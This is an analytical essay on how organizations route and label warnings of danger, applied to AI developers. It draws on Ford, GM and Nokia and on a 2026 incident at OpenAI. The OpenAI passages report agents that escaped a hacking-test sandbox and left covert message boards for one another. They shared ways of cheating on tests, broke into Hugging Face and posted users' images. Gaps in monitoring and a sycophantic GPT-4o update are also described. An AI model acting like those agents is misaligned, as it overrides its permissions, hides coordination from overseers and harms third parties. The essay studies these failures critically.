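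Gioia oversaw about 100 active recall campaigns, and he looked for new problems that either occurred often or had a cause he could trace directly. The few reports of Pinto fires met neither condition. He filed them, including one with photographs of a car in which several people had died. He asked for a review only after seeing a burned-out Pinto at a Ford depot. His colleagues wondered why he had raised the case, and everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall.

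The recall office later learned that Ford had crash-tested 11 Pintos before production. Eight had suffered potentially catastrophic ruptures of the fuel tank, and the other three had modifications that protected it. Staff then compared the Pinto with competing small cars, found it "merely the worst of a bad lot", and again voted against a recall. They had responded to the new evidence by asking whether the car was much worse than its rivals, rather than whether it was safe enough to stay on the road. AI developers could do the same by comparing a dangerous model with a competitor's.

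Gioia blames a cognitive script, a mental structure that people use to interpret a familiar situation and decide how to act. The script was useful because nobody could have examined hundreds of cases from scratch, but it also led him to overlook features it did not include. His script for recalls did not include ethical questions, and he had learned to suppress his emotions to do the job. General Motors later had a related failure when its engineers treated an ignition switch defect as an inconvenience to customers.

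Gioia was explaining events from nearly twenty years earlier, and a script reflects better on him than ambition or fear for his job. He lists such alternatives himself and acknowledges that readers may find his analysis self-serving. He owned a Pinto at the time and sold it to his sister, which supports his account because he probably would not have done so if he had recognized the danger and decided to ignore it.

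Ford's earlier decision not to modify the tank looks more like a calculation. Gioia cites a memo, reported by the journalist Mark Dowie in 1977, that estimated the cost of a fix at $137 million, or $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and trucks. The memo valued the deaths, injuries and burned vehicles that the fix would prevent at

*180 × $200,000 + 180 × $67,000 + 2,100 × $700 = $49.5 million*

People in one part of Ford could therefore put a price on the danger while people in another part failed to notice it. The question of whether "the company" understood the evidence may have no single answer.

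### Stock options and product recalls

If leaders continue because it pays, their pay should help predict safety problems. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, tested this with stock options, which give executives the right to buy shares later at a set price. Executives profit if the share price rises and lose no money of their own if it falls. The researchers followed 386 chief executives of public companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration from 2004 to 2011. They measured the share of each executive's pay that came from options over two years, then counted recalls in the following year. Morgenson (2015), in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, reports that they included recalls of products that could cause death or serious harm and of products that could cause temporary or reversible harm.

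Companies that gave their chief executives a larger share of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall, and had more recalls. Raising the options share from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a later recall by 35%, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Chandler (2016) in *Stock options*. This is probably a relative increase, which would raise a 10% chance of a recall to 13.5%. The effect is large enough to matter, but other causes explain most of the variation between companies.

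The result is a correlation, and boards may grant more stock options at companies where they already want bolder decisions. Recalls are also an awkward measure of how leaders respond to evidence, because a company that recalls a product has acted on a warning. The number of recalls might rise if a chief executive carelessly lets faults through and fall if they hide them. The study is better evidence that incentives affect how many hazards a company creates than that they affect how it responds to known ones.

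Applying the finding to AI developers is harder still, because founders run several of them. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) reports that the researchers found founders "more or less immune" to the effect, perhaps because founders want to protect what they built. Options don't always encourage risk either. Chief Executive's *Stock Market's Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs* describes another study in which executives became more careful once their options had gained a lot of value, since they then had something to lose. Adam Wowak suggested to Morgenson that options could make chief executives "ignore the downside potential" of their actions. If so, incentives work partly by changing what leaders pay attention to, and the two explanations overlap.

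### Five predictions for AI developers

Research on missed markets carries over to warnings of danger in one important respect. The Challenger and Pinto cases show that people can have evidence of danger in front of them, place it in a familiar category and carry on in good faith. They do not show how often this happens, because researchers studied them after people had died. The predictions below apply the idea to AI developers. A fair test compares findings of similar severity and measures the delay from when someone first records a finding, because measuring from when leaders hear of it would leave out part of the delay.

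1. **Developers act late on findings held by people far from the leaders' agenda.** Kaplan's work on fiber optics linked firms' investments to what their chief executives paid attention to. At Thiokol, a manager named Robert Ebeling began a report in October 1985 with the word "HELP!" because the team working on the O-rings could not get support from other departments. The prediction fails if developers respond just as quickly to findings from junior staff and outsiders as to findings on subjects their leaders already discuss.

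2. **Findings that fit an existing repair routine get a faster response than findings that question the development strategy.** NASA strengthened its leak test but had not redesigned the joint when Challenger flew. A patch naturally takes less time than a new strategy, so the fair comparison is the time until the company first takes official action. If developers delay or pause work over a strategic finding as promptly as they start repairing an ordinary flaw, the prediction is wrong.

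3. **Developers reinterpret findings that contradict their idea of themselves.** NASA came to regard the shuttle as an operational vehicle, although Vaughan argues that it was still experimental, and this made it easier to believe that flying was safe. Reinterpreting a result is sometimes correct, so the test is whether a developer demands stronger proof for unwelcome findings than for flattering ones. Equal standards for both would count against the prediction, as would a developer that accepts an unwelcome result in its evaluators' own terms and acts on it.

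4. **Leaders responsible for a program continue it longer after bad results.** The evidence here gives this prediction the least support. Mulloy kept waiving a constraint he had imposed himself, but he joined the booster program in 1982, after others had designed the joint. Morgenson also reports that recalls were less common at companies led by their founders. Evidence against the prediction would be founders and program heads who stop as early as newcomers shown the same results.

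5. **Near misses reassure, visible harm changes behavior, and the change fades.** Each safe return of the shuttle reassured NASA, and experiments on near misses have found a similar effect. Ford recalled the Pinto in 1978, after press coverage, a large jury award and a federal finding that the car was defective. The prediction fails if developers tighten their practices as much after a near miss as after visible harm, or if new safeguards remain in force for years without another incident. Researchers must classify each event before they look at the response. OpenAI's two-week training pause after the Hugging Face break-in would count against the prediction if the break-in was a near miss, and in its favor if it was visible harm.

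## Which warnings reach the people who can act on them?

Prediction 1 is that AI developers act late on findings held by people far from the leaders' agenda. OpenAI is the most detailed case so far. In August 2026 the company published a timeline of what its staff had noticed in the weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face. In September reporters revealed what two employees had told executives months earlier. Some of these warnings apparently never reached anyone senior enough to see the whole problem. Others did reach such people, but the tests continued.

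### How a company directs its managers' attention

The attention-based view explains what a company does by how it distributes its managers' attention. Ocasio (1997) builds the theory from three principles in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*.

He starts with individual decision-makers, whose actions depend on which issues and answers they focus on. Issues are the problems, opportunities and threats that managers have categories for, and answers are the actions they have at hand, such as routines, projects and proposals. Attention here includes noticing something, interpreting it and spending time on it, so a manager who reads a warning and takes it for something minor has still attended to it, though badly. Familiar work needs less deliberate attention, so an engineer who handles alerts every week may dismiss one without thinking.

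People's focus also depends on their situation. Ocasio relies on field experiments by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues, who watched whether people littered in parks and parking garages. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and even less where they could see a single piece of litter, apparently because it reminded them of the rule against littering. Ocasio concludes that the situation explains more of what people attend to than their character does. By this reasoning, an on-call engineer deciding whether an alert justifies interrupting a colleague's work might judge the same facts differently from a committee that meets to ask whether a model is dangerous.

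The last principle is that the company creates most of these situations. Its rules, resources and relationships determine which issues reach which decision-makers, and which answers are available to them. Ocasio calls the routes "channels", which would include a weekly meeting, a report template or an on-call schedule. He cites Joseph Bower's 1970 study of investment decisions in a large American company, where managers at each stage of the process defined the situation differently and cared about different issues. The executives who approved a proposal could therefore understand it differently from the people who started it.

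If the channels stay the same, a careless executive's successor may therefore miss the same warnings. An AI company might also lack a channel for warnings that aren't test scores. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides a route for test scores to reach the Safety Advisory Group and then the chief executive. But an engineer who notices something odd during a test has no score to report, and the company's incident plan helps only once someone decides an incident has occurred.

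Researchers have tested some parts of the attention-based view much better than others. In *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*, Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues (2024) consider it established that top managers' attention affects how companies adapt and innovate, partly because of Eggers and Kaplan's fiber-optics study. They also consider it established that formal structure and communication channels shape a company's agenda and decisions. Ocasio, who founded the theory, is one of the five authors, so this is partly his assessment of his own work.

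Researchers know less about how attention moves. The 1997 theory did not cover how channels change. In 2018 Ocasio and others proposed that communication and power influence these shifts, but according to the 2024 review, the idea still needs more support. This is a serious gap for anyone studying warnings, who often needs to know how a subject that leaders don't discuss gets onto their agenda. One of the few relevant findings comes from the telecommunications company Ericsson, where employees revived or reinvented channels that a top-down restructuring had disrupted.

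The review also describes a study of American banks from 2002 to 2010, which comes closer to a test of warnings. Banks whose top managers gave focused and consistent attention were better able to respond to the mortgage crisis by reducing their exposure to real estate loans. A single alarming meeting may therefore achieve little if leaders move on within a month.

### Fear and silence at Nokia

A warning can also fail to reach the people who can act on it because the person who has it keeps quiet. Joseph and colleagues note that research on attention has largely ignored emotions. The best-known attempt to include them is a study of Nokia, the Finnish company that once dominated the mobile phone market.

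Timo Vuori and Quy Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, examined Nokia's rapid decline between 2005 and 2010, the period in which Apple introduced the iPhone. They drew on 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. They found that fear was common at both levels of management, with top managers afraid of competitors and shareholders, and middle managers afraid of their superiors and one another.

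Together these fears distorted what each group told the other. Top managers pressed for faster results without fully revealing how serious the outside threat was. Middle managers, worried about their own position, became less willing to pass on bad news about the company's technology. Top managers then overestimated what Nokia could build, and put the next phone ahead of longer-term work on the software later phones would need.

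Nokia's structure helped produce the fear. Top managers spent their time on markets and investors, and middle managers on internal targets and rivalries, so each group worried about the problems it dealt with. Top managers put pressure on middle managers, who reassured them in return, through channels that should have combined the two groups' knowledge.

The interviewees were explaining a famous failure in hindsight, and fear is a more sympathetic reason for silence than ambition or ignorance. Gioia's account of his work at Ford has the same weakness. The study also covers only one company, so we can't learn from it how often frightened managers keep quiet at companies that do well. Nokia might have lost to Apple even with perfectly honest reports. But Vuori and Huy do establish fairly well one way that people in a company can know about a problem while its leaders do not.

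The 2024 review summarizes Vuori's later point that people's emotional reactions depend on their position in an organization. If their work shows them only local consequences, they will react only to those. Physical objects also tend to provoke stronger reactions than descriptions do. An engineer looking at an alert about a test environment sees nothing like the burned-out Pinto that moved Gioia to ask for a review.

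### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI also describes the two months before the break-in. The table below separates what people knew at the time from what investigators reconstructed afterward.

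| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what | What they decided | Who did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no decision | The leaders who later handled the July outage were unaware of the board |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop | The same leaders; OpenAI does not say whether anyone else senior heard |
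| July 4–7 | Agents' activity caused an outage of a shared service, and responders found on July 5 that the service was compromised | Staff took it offline, repaired it and restarted the tests on July 7 | Leaders of the response did not recognize the board or its significance |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data | OpenAI had not yet connected the break-in to its agents |
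| July 19–21 | A security tool flagged unusual activity, and on July 20 investigators linked it to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests, informed Hugging Face and went public on July 21 | Executives now received regular reports |

The break-in peaked between July 11 and 13. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until a week later. For part of that week, the company was asking Hugging Face, as any customer might, whether the attacker had affected its own data.

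Staff at OpenAI already had most of the information. In May, a team had seen that agents were leaving each other messages and getting online. In June, responders had seen agents moving through the network, and in July others found that the company no longer controlled a shared service. Together, these observations would have suggested that agents were cooperating across tests and gaining access they were not supposed to have, but nobody seems to have combined them. The company lacked what Joseph and colleagues call "coherence" in the 2024 review, meaning attention that people across an organization have aligned on the same issue.

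The June 27 and July 5 alerts both came from security monitoring and went to incident responders, eight days apart, so neither time nor organizational distance explains much of the failure between them. Yet OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to the leaders responsible" in July. This wording leaves open whether nobody told the leaders, or somebody did and they didn't see why it mattered.

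The missing knowledge probably affected the repair. Staff handled the outage as a security incident, though OpenAI later also classified it as a misalignment problem. They closed the weaknesses they had found, and rebuilding the service wiped the message board as a side effect. The day after the tests restarted, agents created a new one. Leaders who believed they were fixing a compromised service could reasonably think they had finished, whereas knowing that agents had been cooperating for weeks would have given them reason to expect a new board.

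OpenAI does not explain why on-call staff let the June test continue. One plausible explanation is that hacking did not alarm them in a test of hacking, where it could be a sign that the test was working. NASA's engineers had come to see O-ring damage in much the same way. The on-call staff may also have felt they had no right to stop somebody else's work. OpenAI's list of reforms includes clarifying who has the right to pause or end an activity, which suggests that not everyone knew this in June.

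All of this depends heavily on OpenAI's own account. The company engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. But Forlini reports that it asked METR and Redwood Research, the organizations that investigated the agents' behavior, to look only at July 7 to 13. Their review therefore excludes the May observation, the June decision and the first response to the outage. More records may emerge because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states have asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

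### The employees who wrote to executives

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that staff were not properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times revealed the exchange in a report that Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The reporters saw the messages, but the claim that OpenAI added no security protocols afterward comes from the employees.

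Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved, according to a Chinese account of the report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). The account does not identify the executives who answered the emails, so we can't assume that Brockman or Stuckey did.

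If the employees are right, OpenAI had divided responsibility in a way that would be risky under Ocasio's theory. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a model's safeguards, while other executives made many of the decisions about security in the company's daily work. A complaint about poor monitoring *during* a safety test concerns both, and each side could reasonably have thought the other was responsible for handling it. This is an inference from the division of labor, and nothing in the reporting shows that it happened.

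Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company takes any security report or concern seriously, has internal channels for raising problems and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers report. He acknowledged that it needs to improve its security practices faster and said it had slowed some AI development. As 凤凰网 reports it, he did not address the emails directly. Nor was it really in dispute that channels existed, since the two employees had reached the executives.

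The employees said other staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company had either ignored them or acted too slowly. Reuters found that complaints about how OpenAI protected its technology from spies and thieves went back further. Five people told its reporters that staff had taken concerns about lax controls to top leaders and the board, starting before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). These complaints were not about model behavior, so they are only indirect evidence about safety tests.

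OpenAI's spokeswoman Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the program "doing its job". One source said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026, after the break-in and years after the first complaints. If that is accurate, the company could find engineers for security work once it decided the problem was important enough.

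### Warnings that never arrived and warnings that lost

The late-May observation seems never to have reached the leaders who needed it. The emails did reach executives, who put the release schedule first. From outside, both cases look like a company ignoring its own staff, but they call for different remedies. OpenAI could fix the first problem with better reporting rules. Those rules wouldn't have fixed the second, because the executives would have received the emails sooner but had already made their decision.

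The June 27 alert is harder to classify. It reached people who could at least advise on whether to stop the test, and they investigated it before letting the test continue. The warning was thus overruled at a low level, apparently before anyone who could see the whole problem had considered it. A company can cause this unintentionally by giving on-call staff responsibility for an alert but showing them only one test.

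Executives at a fast-growing company hear many more concerns than they can act on, and some concerns are wrong, so the fact that they rejected a warning does not show that it was right. It is more useful to ask whether they examined this one. According to the Times, the employees asked whether monitoring was adequate, and the executives told them when the tests had to be finished. If that was the whole reply, the executives answered an easier question and left the original one open. Ford's recall office had also answered an easier question when it compared the Pinto with its rivals.

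The reply could mean that the executives thought the risk was small, perhaps because earlier tests had ended without trouble, or that they understood the risk and decided a late release would be worse. An outsider can't tell which from the emails as reported.

Fear explains little of what we know about OpenAI before July. Two employees were willing to write to top executives, and there is no evidence that the team in May kept quiet to protect itself. It may not have grasped the significance of what it saw, or it may have reported it to someone who didn't. But OpenAI's problem could lead to Nokia's. An employee who sees colleagues' concerns answered with the release schedule may conclude that the next email is not worth the trouble. The dispute over the three researchers OpenAI fired in October could have a similar effect, whichever side is right, if their colleagues believe they were fired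 for speaking out.

### How much does hindsight excuse?

OpenAI's defense is that the signals look clearer now than they did then. In the technical report, it writes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post from the same day, it writes "should have" instead, and concedes that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. "Should have" implies that staff had good reason to act at the time, while "could have" leaves open that the signals were ambiguous.

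The defense is fairly strong for the May observation. Readers of the table know what happened next, which the team could not have known. OpenAI also doesn't disclose how many other oddities its staff saw that spring, most of which presumably came to nothing. If there were hundreds, picking out this one would have taken luck as well as judgment. Vaughan made the same point about the shuttle's O-rings.

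The June decision is harder to excuse, because responders had already worked out what was happening. To pause the test, they needed only to think that agents moving through OpenAI's network deserved a closer look, not to foresee an attack on another company. Judging the decision also depends on how disruptive a pause would have been, which is unknown, although the executives' reply to the emails suggests that time was scarce.

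Hindsight is even less of an excuse by July 5, since staff had confirmed a serious compromise and restarted the tests two days later. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), published by the security advisory firm IANS, faculty member Jake Williams argues that the security team knew what its agents were doing and still failed to add monitoring that would catch the next attempt. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". That is too harsh if it suggests that staff did nothing, because they repaired the service, revoked access and warned the maker of the software. His narrower point about monitoring holds up well, because OpenAI acknowledges that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this estimate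 also benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation specifically to catch this kind of behavior.

The emails are the best evidence against OpenAI's defense, because employees wrote them before anyone knew the outcome. The employees identified the weakness the company later admitted, poor monitoring of tests. As far as the reporting shows, they did not predict that agents would attack another company. The reporting is also subject to a selection effect, because reporters looked for ignored warnings after the break-in, and employees whose worries came to nothing had no story to offer them. So although the emails show that someone at OpenAI saw the gap in time, they do not show that executives could easily have told this warning from the others they received.

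### How well does prediction 1 hold up?

The difference in response times is not strong evidence for the prediction, which calls for a comparison between findings of similar severity. Staff took the shared service offline the day after it failed late on July 4. Responders deliberately shut down the message board on July 20, about eight weeks after an internal team saw an agent on it in late May. The faster response followed an outage, which interrupts everyone's work, and by July 5 responders had also found a much more obvious compromise than the team had seen in May.

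A smaller case from outside the company comes closer to testing the prediction. In September 2026 Patrick Wardle's team at the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, found a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. According to 凤凰网, the team reported it through OpenAI's official program for such flaws, but no one acted on it. Wardle then contacted friends at the company and Stuckey, who responded promptly and got it to the right engineers. This is the sort of comparison the prediction needs, because the flaw was equally serious before and after those messages and only the channel had changed. However, it is Wardle's own account of a single flaw, and it conflicts with Pusateri's statement that the company acts on such reports immediately.

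Access to senior people did not always help. Researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey at first criticized how far they had gone, writing in a chat channel they shared with the company. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The two employees got their concerns to top executives but, by their account, changed nothing. The evidence from OpenAI suggests that whether leaders want to discuss a finding matters more than how close it gets to them in the hierarchy.

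The release schedule is a competing explanation. If executives cared mostly about shipping on time, they would have rejected even a perfectly delivered warning, and outsiders could predict this without knowing anything about channels. This explains the emails at least as well as the attention-based view does. It explains the late-May observation less well, because nobody with a stake in the schedule seems to have considered that finding and rejected it. The prediction therefore holds in a modest form, in which poor channels probably delayed OpenAI's response to some of the evidence and competing priorities probably outweighed the rest.

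The June 27 alert also shows a flaw in how the prediction measures failure. Responders investigated promptly, so a count of days would record a fast response even though they decided to let the test continue. Studies of response times would need to record what staff decided as well as when they first looked.

OpenAI paused training after the incident and has also changed its rule for deciding whether to pause an activity. Its monitors now alert researchers and security engineers directly, and for the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have favored stopping the test on June 27, since the alert was real, but only if a person or software had classed agents hacking during a hacking test as severe.

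## How does the label put on a finding affect the response?

An issue label is the category people assign to a finding, such as outage, security flaw, product complaint or misalignment (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions). In a large company, the label often determines which team takes over, what it looks for and how soon it must finish. This is the reasoning behind prediction 2, that findings fitting an existing repair routine get a faster response than findings that cast doubt on the development strategy.

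### Threats, opportunities and rigid responses

Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson brought labels into the study of strategy in *Categorizing Strategic Issues* (1987). They started from the psychological finding that people sort new things by their resemblance to typical examples, then assume the new things share the category's other features. A manager who has called a new law a threat will more easily notice and remember facts that fit the label, and may fill any gaps with features of earlier threats.

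Dutton and Jackson defined a threat as a situation in which managers expect a loss and feel they have little control, and an opportunity as one in which they expect a gain and feel they have a fair amount of control. They predicted that managers who saw a threat would take larger actions aimed at their own organization, while those who saw an opportunity would involve more people and aim their actions outside it. König and colleagues later separated expected loss from felt control in their study of booksellers and telecom companies.

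The two researchers then studied how managers choose between the labels. For *Discerning Threats and Opportunities* (1988), they surveyed managers about the features they associated with each label, and ran an experiment in which managers judged a business issue based on varying information. Managers reacted more strongly to cues of threat than to cues of opportunity. However, they were judging threats to an organization, and managers may not see a product that endangers outsiders as a threat to their company until the company is sued.

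An alarming label can also make a response worse. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Dutton reviewed research on individuals, groups and organizations under threat. They argued that people who feel threatened consult fewer sources and rely more on what they already believe, while control moves to fewer people at the top, and that the organization then falls back on what it has practiced most. This helps when the danger is familiar, such as a fire a crew has trained for, but does harm when the danger is new. Gilbert's newspapers, for example, spent money on websites and filled them with print articles. Much of the evidence came from individuals and small groups, so the theory's application to whole companies is less certain.

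### "Customer convenience" at General Motors

General Motors gave a deadly defect a mild label. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars, the ignition switch turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, steering and braking became harder, and the airbags lost power, so they did not inflate in a crash.

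GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the company had taken more than a decade to recall the cars. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch Recalls* (2014) traced much of the delay to how engineers classified the stalls in 2004 and 2005. The engineers treated the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience" because a driver could still steer and brake a stalled car. They had not realized that the airbags would be off, even though GM had designed the cars that way.

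At GM, cost would not have been a good reason to leave a safety defect in place, but committees could weigh cost against an inconvenience. In March 2005, one review concluded that the possible fixes took too long, cost too much and did not amount to "an acceptable business case". That December, GM sent dealers a bulletin suggesting that customers take heavy items off their key rings. In 2006, the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version without changing the part number, which later confused investigators comparing older and newer cars.

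In a 2007 crash report, a Wisconsin state trooper linked the ignition switch to the airbags' failure to deploy. GM had a copy in its files but did not begin the recall until February 2014. The recall eventually covered about 2.6 million cars, and GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. In 2015, GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case.

The case is strong evidence that labels matter because, in the records, the label comes before the discussion of cost. But the label came from a mistaken belief about how the car worked, and engineers who knew about the airbags would presumably have chosen a different one. GM also made the label harder to correct. In a 2008 presentation, it told employees to write "issue" or "condition" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". Lawyers have good reason to discourage careless accusations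 in company files, but an engineer who follows such advice will struggle to tell colleagues that a problem labeled a matter of convenience is killing people.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI's testers noticed a flaw that the company had no established way to classify. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, the company explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

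Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small share of users who received the update with those of everyone else, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it, said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They had discussed its tone and style, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the launch process didn't include a test for it.

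OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluation scores because a few people thought it seemed "slightly off." It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision. Bad scores would have been a recognized reason to stop, but nobody had settled how much weight to give such impressions.

OpenAI had added a training signal in the update based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often rate agreeable answers highly. The A/B test also measured whether users liked the result. A model that had learned to please users would be likely to pass, so the test added less independent evidence than it seemed to.

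Commercial incentives favored the same interpretation. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, The New York Times, 2025) reported that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. Managers could have read this as proof of a better product, a more profitable one, or both.

After the launch, users quickly named the problem and posted examples of absurd praise. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. The next day, within four days of the launch, it began a routine rollback to the previous version. The testers' vaguer warning had not delayed the release.

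OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It said problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality would be reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. This gave testers' impressions a formal status they had lacked in April. OpenAI also promised tests for sycophancy and an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give early feedback.

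Measured behavior has improved since then. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in a test designed to provoke them. But many users missed GPT-4o, so the company restored it for paying customers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 because the safer version was not connecting with users, and set a target for growth. OpenAI was therefore still under the pressure that had led it to favor the numbers in April. It withdrew a model release in September 2026, but that release raised security worries, so the withdrawal does not show whether testers' impressions alone can now stop a launch.

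### From security incident to misalignment

OpenAI (2026) published its first statement about the Hugging Face break-in on July 21 under the heading "Security", and Sam Altman called it "a significant security incident". Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, saw it as a reason to take misalignment seriously, according to *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. People at OpenAI were therefore using both labels, security and misalignment, from early on. By July 29, OpenAI was working with METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of the models' behavior.

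In September, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" because the agents had compromised another company's platform. It had since understood that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Given Carroll's comment and the outside assessment, this statement is probably better evidence of when the company's official account changed than of when its researchers changed their minds.

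A separate episode shows how the misalignment label affected disclosure. In May and June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research environment left thousands of messages for one another on DseWiki, a dormant German website for programmers. OpenAI acknowledged this on September 5, the day after outside researchers and Reuters revealed it. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be reported in research publications. By contrast, the Hugging Face break-in went through the ordinary process for security incidents, and OpenAI disclosed its role one day after discovering it.

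The two episodes differed in severity as well as in label. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, whereas the agents at Hugging Face reached a working company's internal systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts this distinction, noting that a European code of practice signed by OpenAI gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report other serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, the European Commission received a report about the wiki but would not say when. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident.

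The research label may have delayed disclosure more than it delayed the staff's response. SiliconANGLE reports that the first visits to the wiki from OpenAI's own network came on June 21, apparently from a person browsing, and that the editing stopped the next day. Someone at OpenAI may have noticed the editing and ended it within a day, or the run may have finished on its own.

A company can also choose a label for its consequences. The Jerusalem Post's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals* says four people told Reuters that some inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted attempts to widen the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation. Its spokesperson added that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. That answer is fair if the subject is a break-in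 at one company, but weaker if the subject is misalignment, because in both incidents agents had built a message board and used it to share ways of cheating on tests.

### What each label suggests fixing

OpenAI's August reports contain remedies for more than one diagnosis. The table groups the remedies by the label that best explains each one, and includes a third label that OpenAI did not emphasize.

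| Issue label | What investigators would want to know | Remedies OpenAI announced |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaw | How the agents got out | More isolated test environments, tighter network limits, continuous security testing |
| Misalignment | Why the models did it, and where else they had done it | Training models to stop when a task is impossible, to distrust unauthorized instructions and to stay within their permissions |
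| Management failure | Who let the tests continue, and why | Clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run |

The repairs on July 5 and 6 all fit the first row. Staff removed a shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted what agents could request. These were sensible measures against an intruder. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that built the next message board had trained while the earlier one existed. Training may have reinforced the habit, and repairing a service does not change what a model has learned.

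Staff who saw the problem as misalignment that week would have had reason to examine the training and the tests before restarting. When OpenAI did so after the break-in, it found that attempts at complex cheating had become more common over a training run that contributed to the main model. It also found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing those tasks, or giving the agents an acceptable way to give up, might have reduced the pressure to look for answers elsewhere.

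The new label also widened the search. OpenAI is now reviewing agents' past activity month by month, working backward from the break-in. By September 25, it had notified dozens of third parties and found 53 cases in which agents had posted users' images to hosting sites, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). OpenAI would have had little reason to look for these cases if it had been investigating only how agents entered Hugging Face.

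The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI knows it has a problem but wrongly takes it to be mostly "prosaic", meaning an ordinary engineering matter. He worries that the company confuses suppressing the symptoms of misalignment with reducing the misalignment itself.

OpenAI did more than patch its servers, and the charge is too strong if it suggests otherwise. The company announced new alignment training, said it was looking for general techniques that would work against unforeseen problems, and kept its largest training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. But much of the training it described targets the behavior seen in July, and the announcement is not evidence that the training works.

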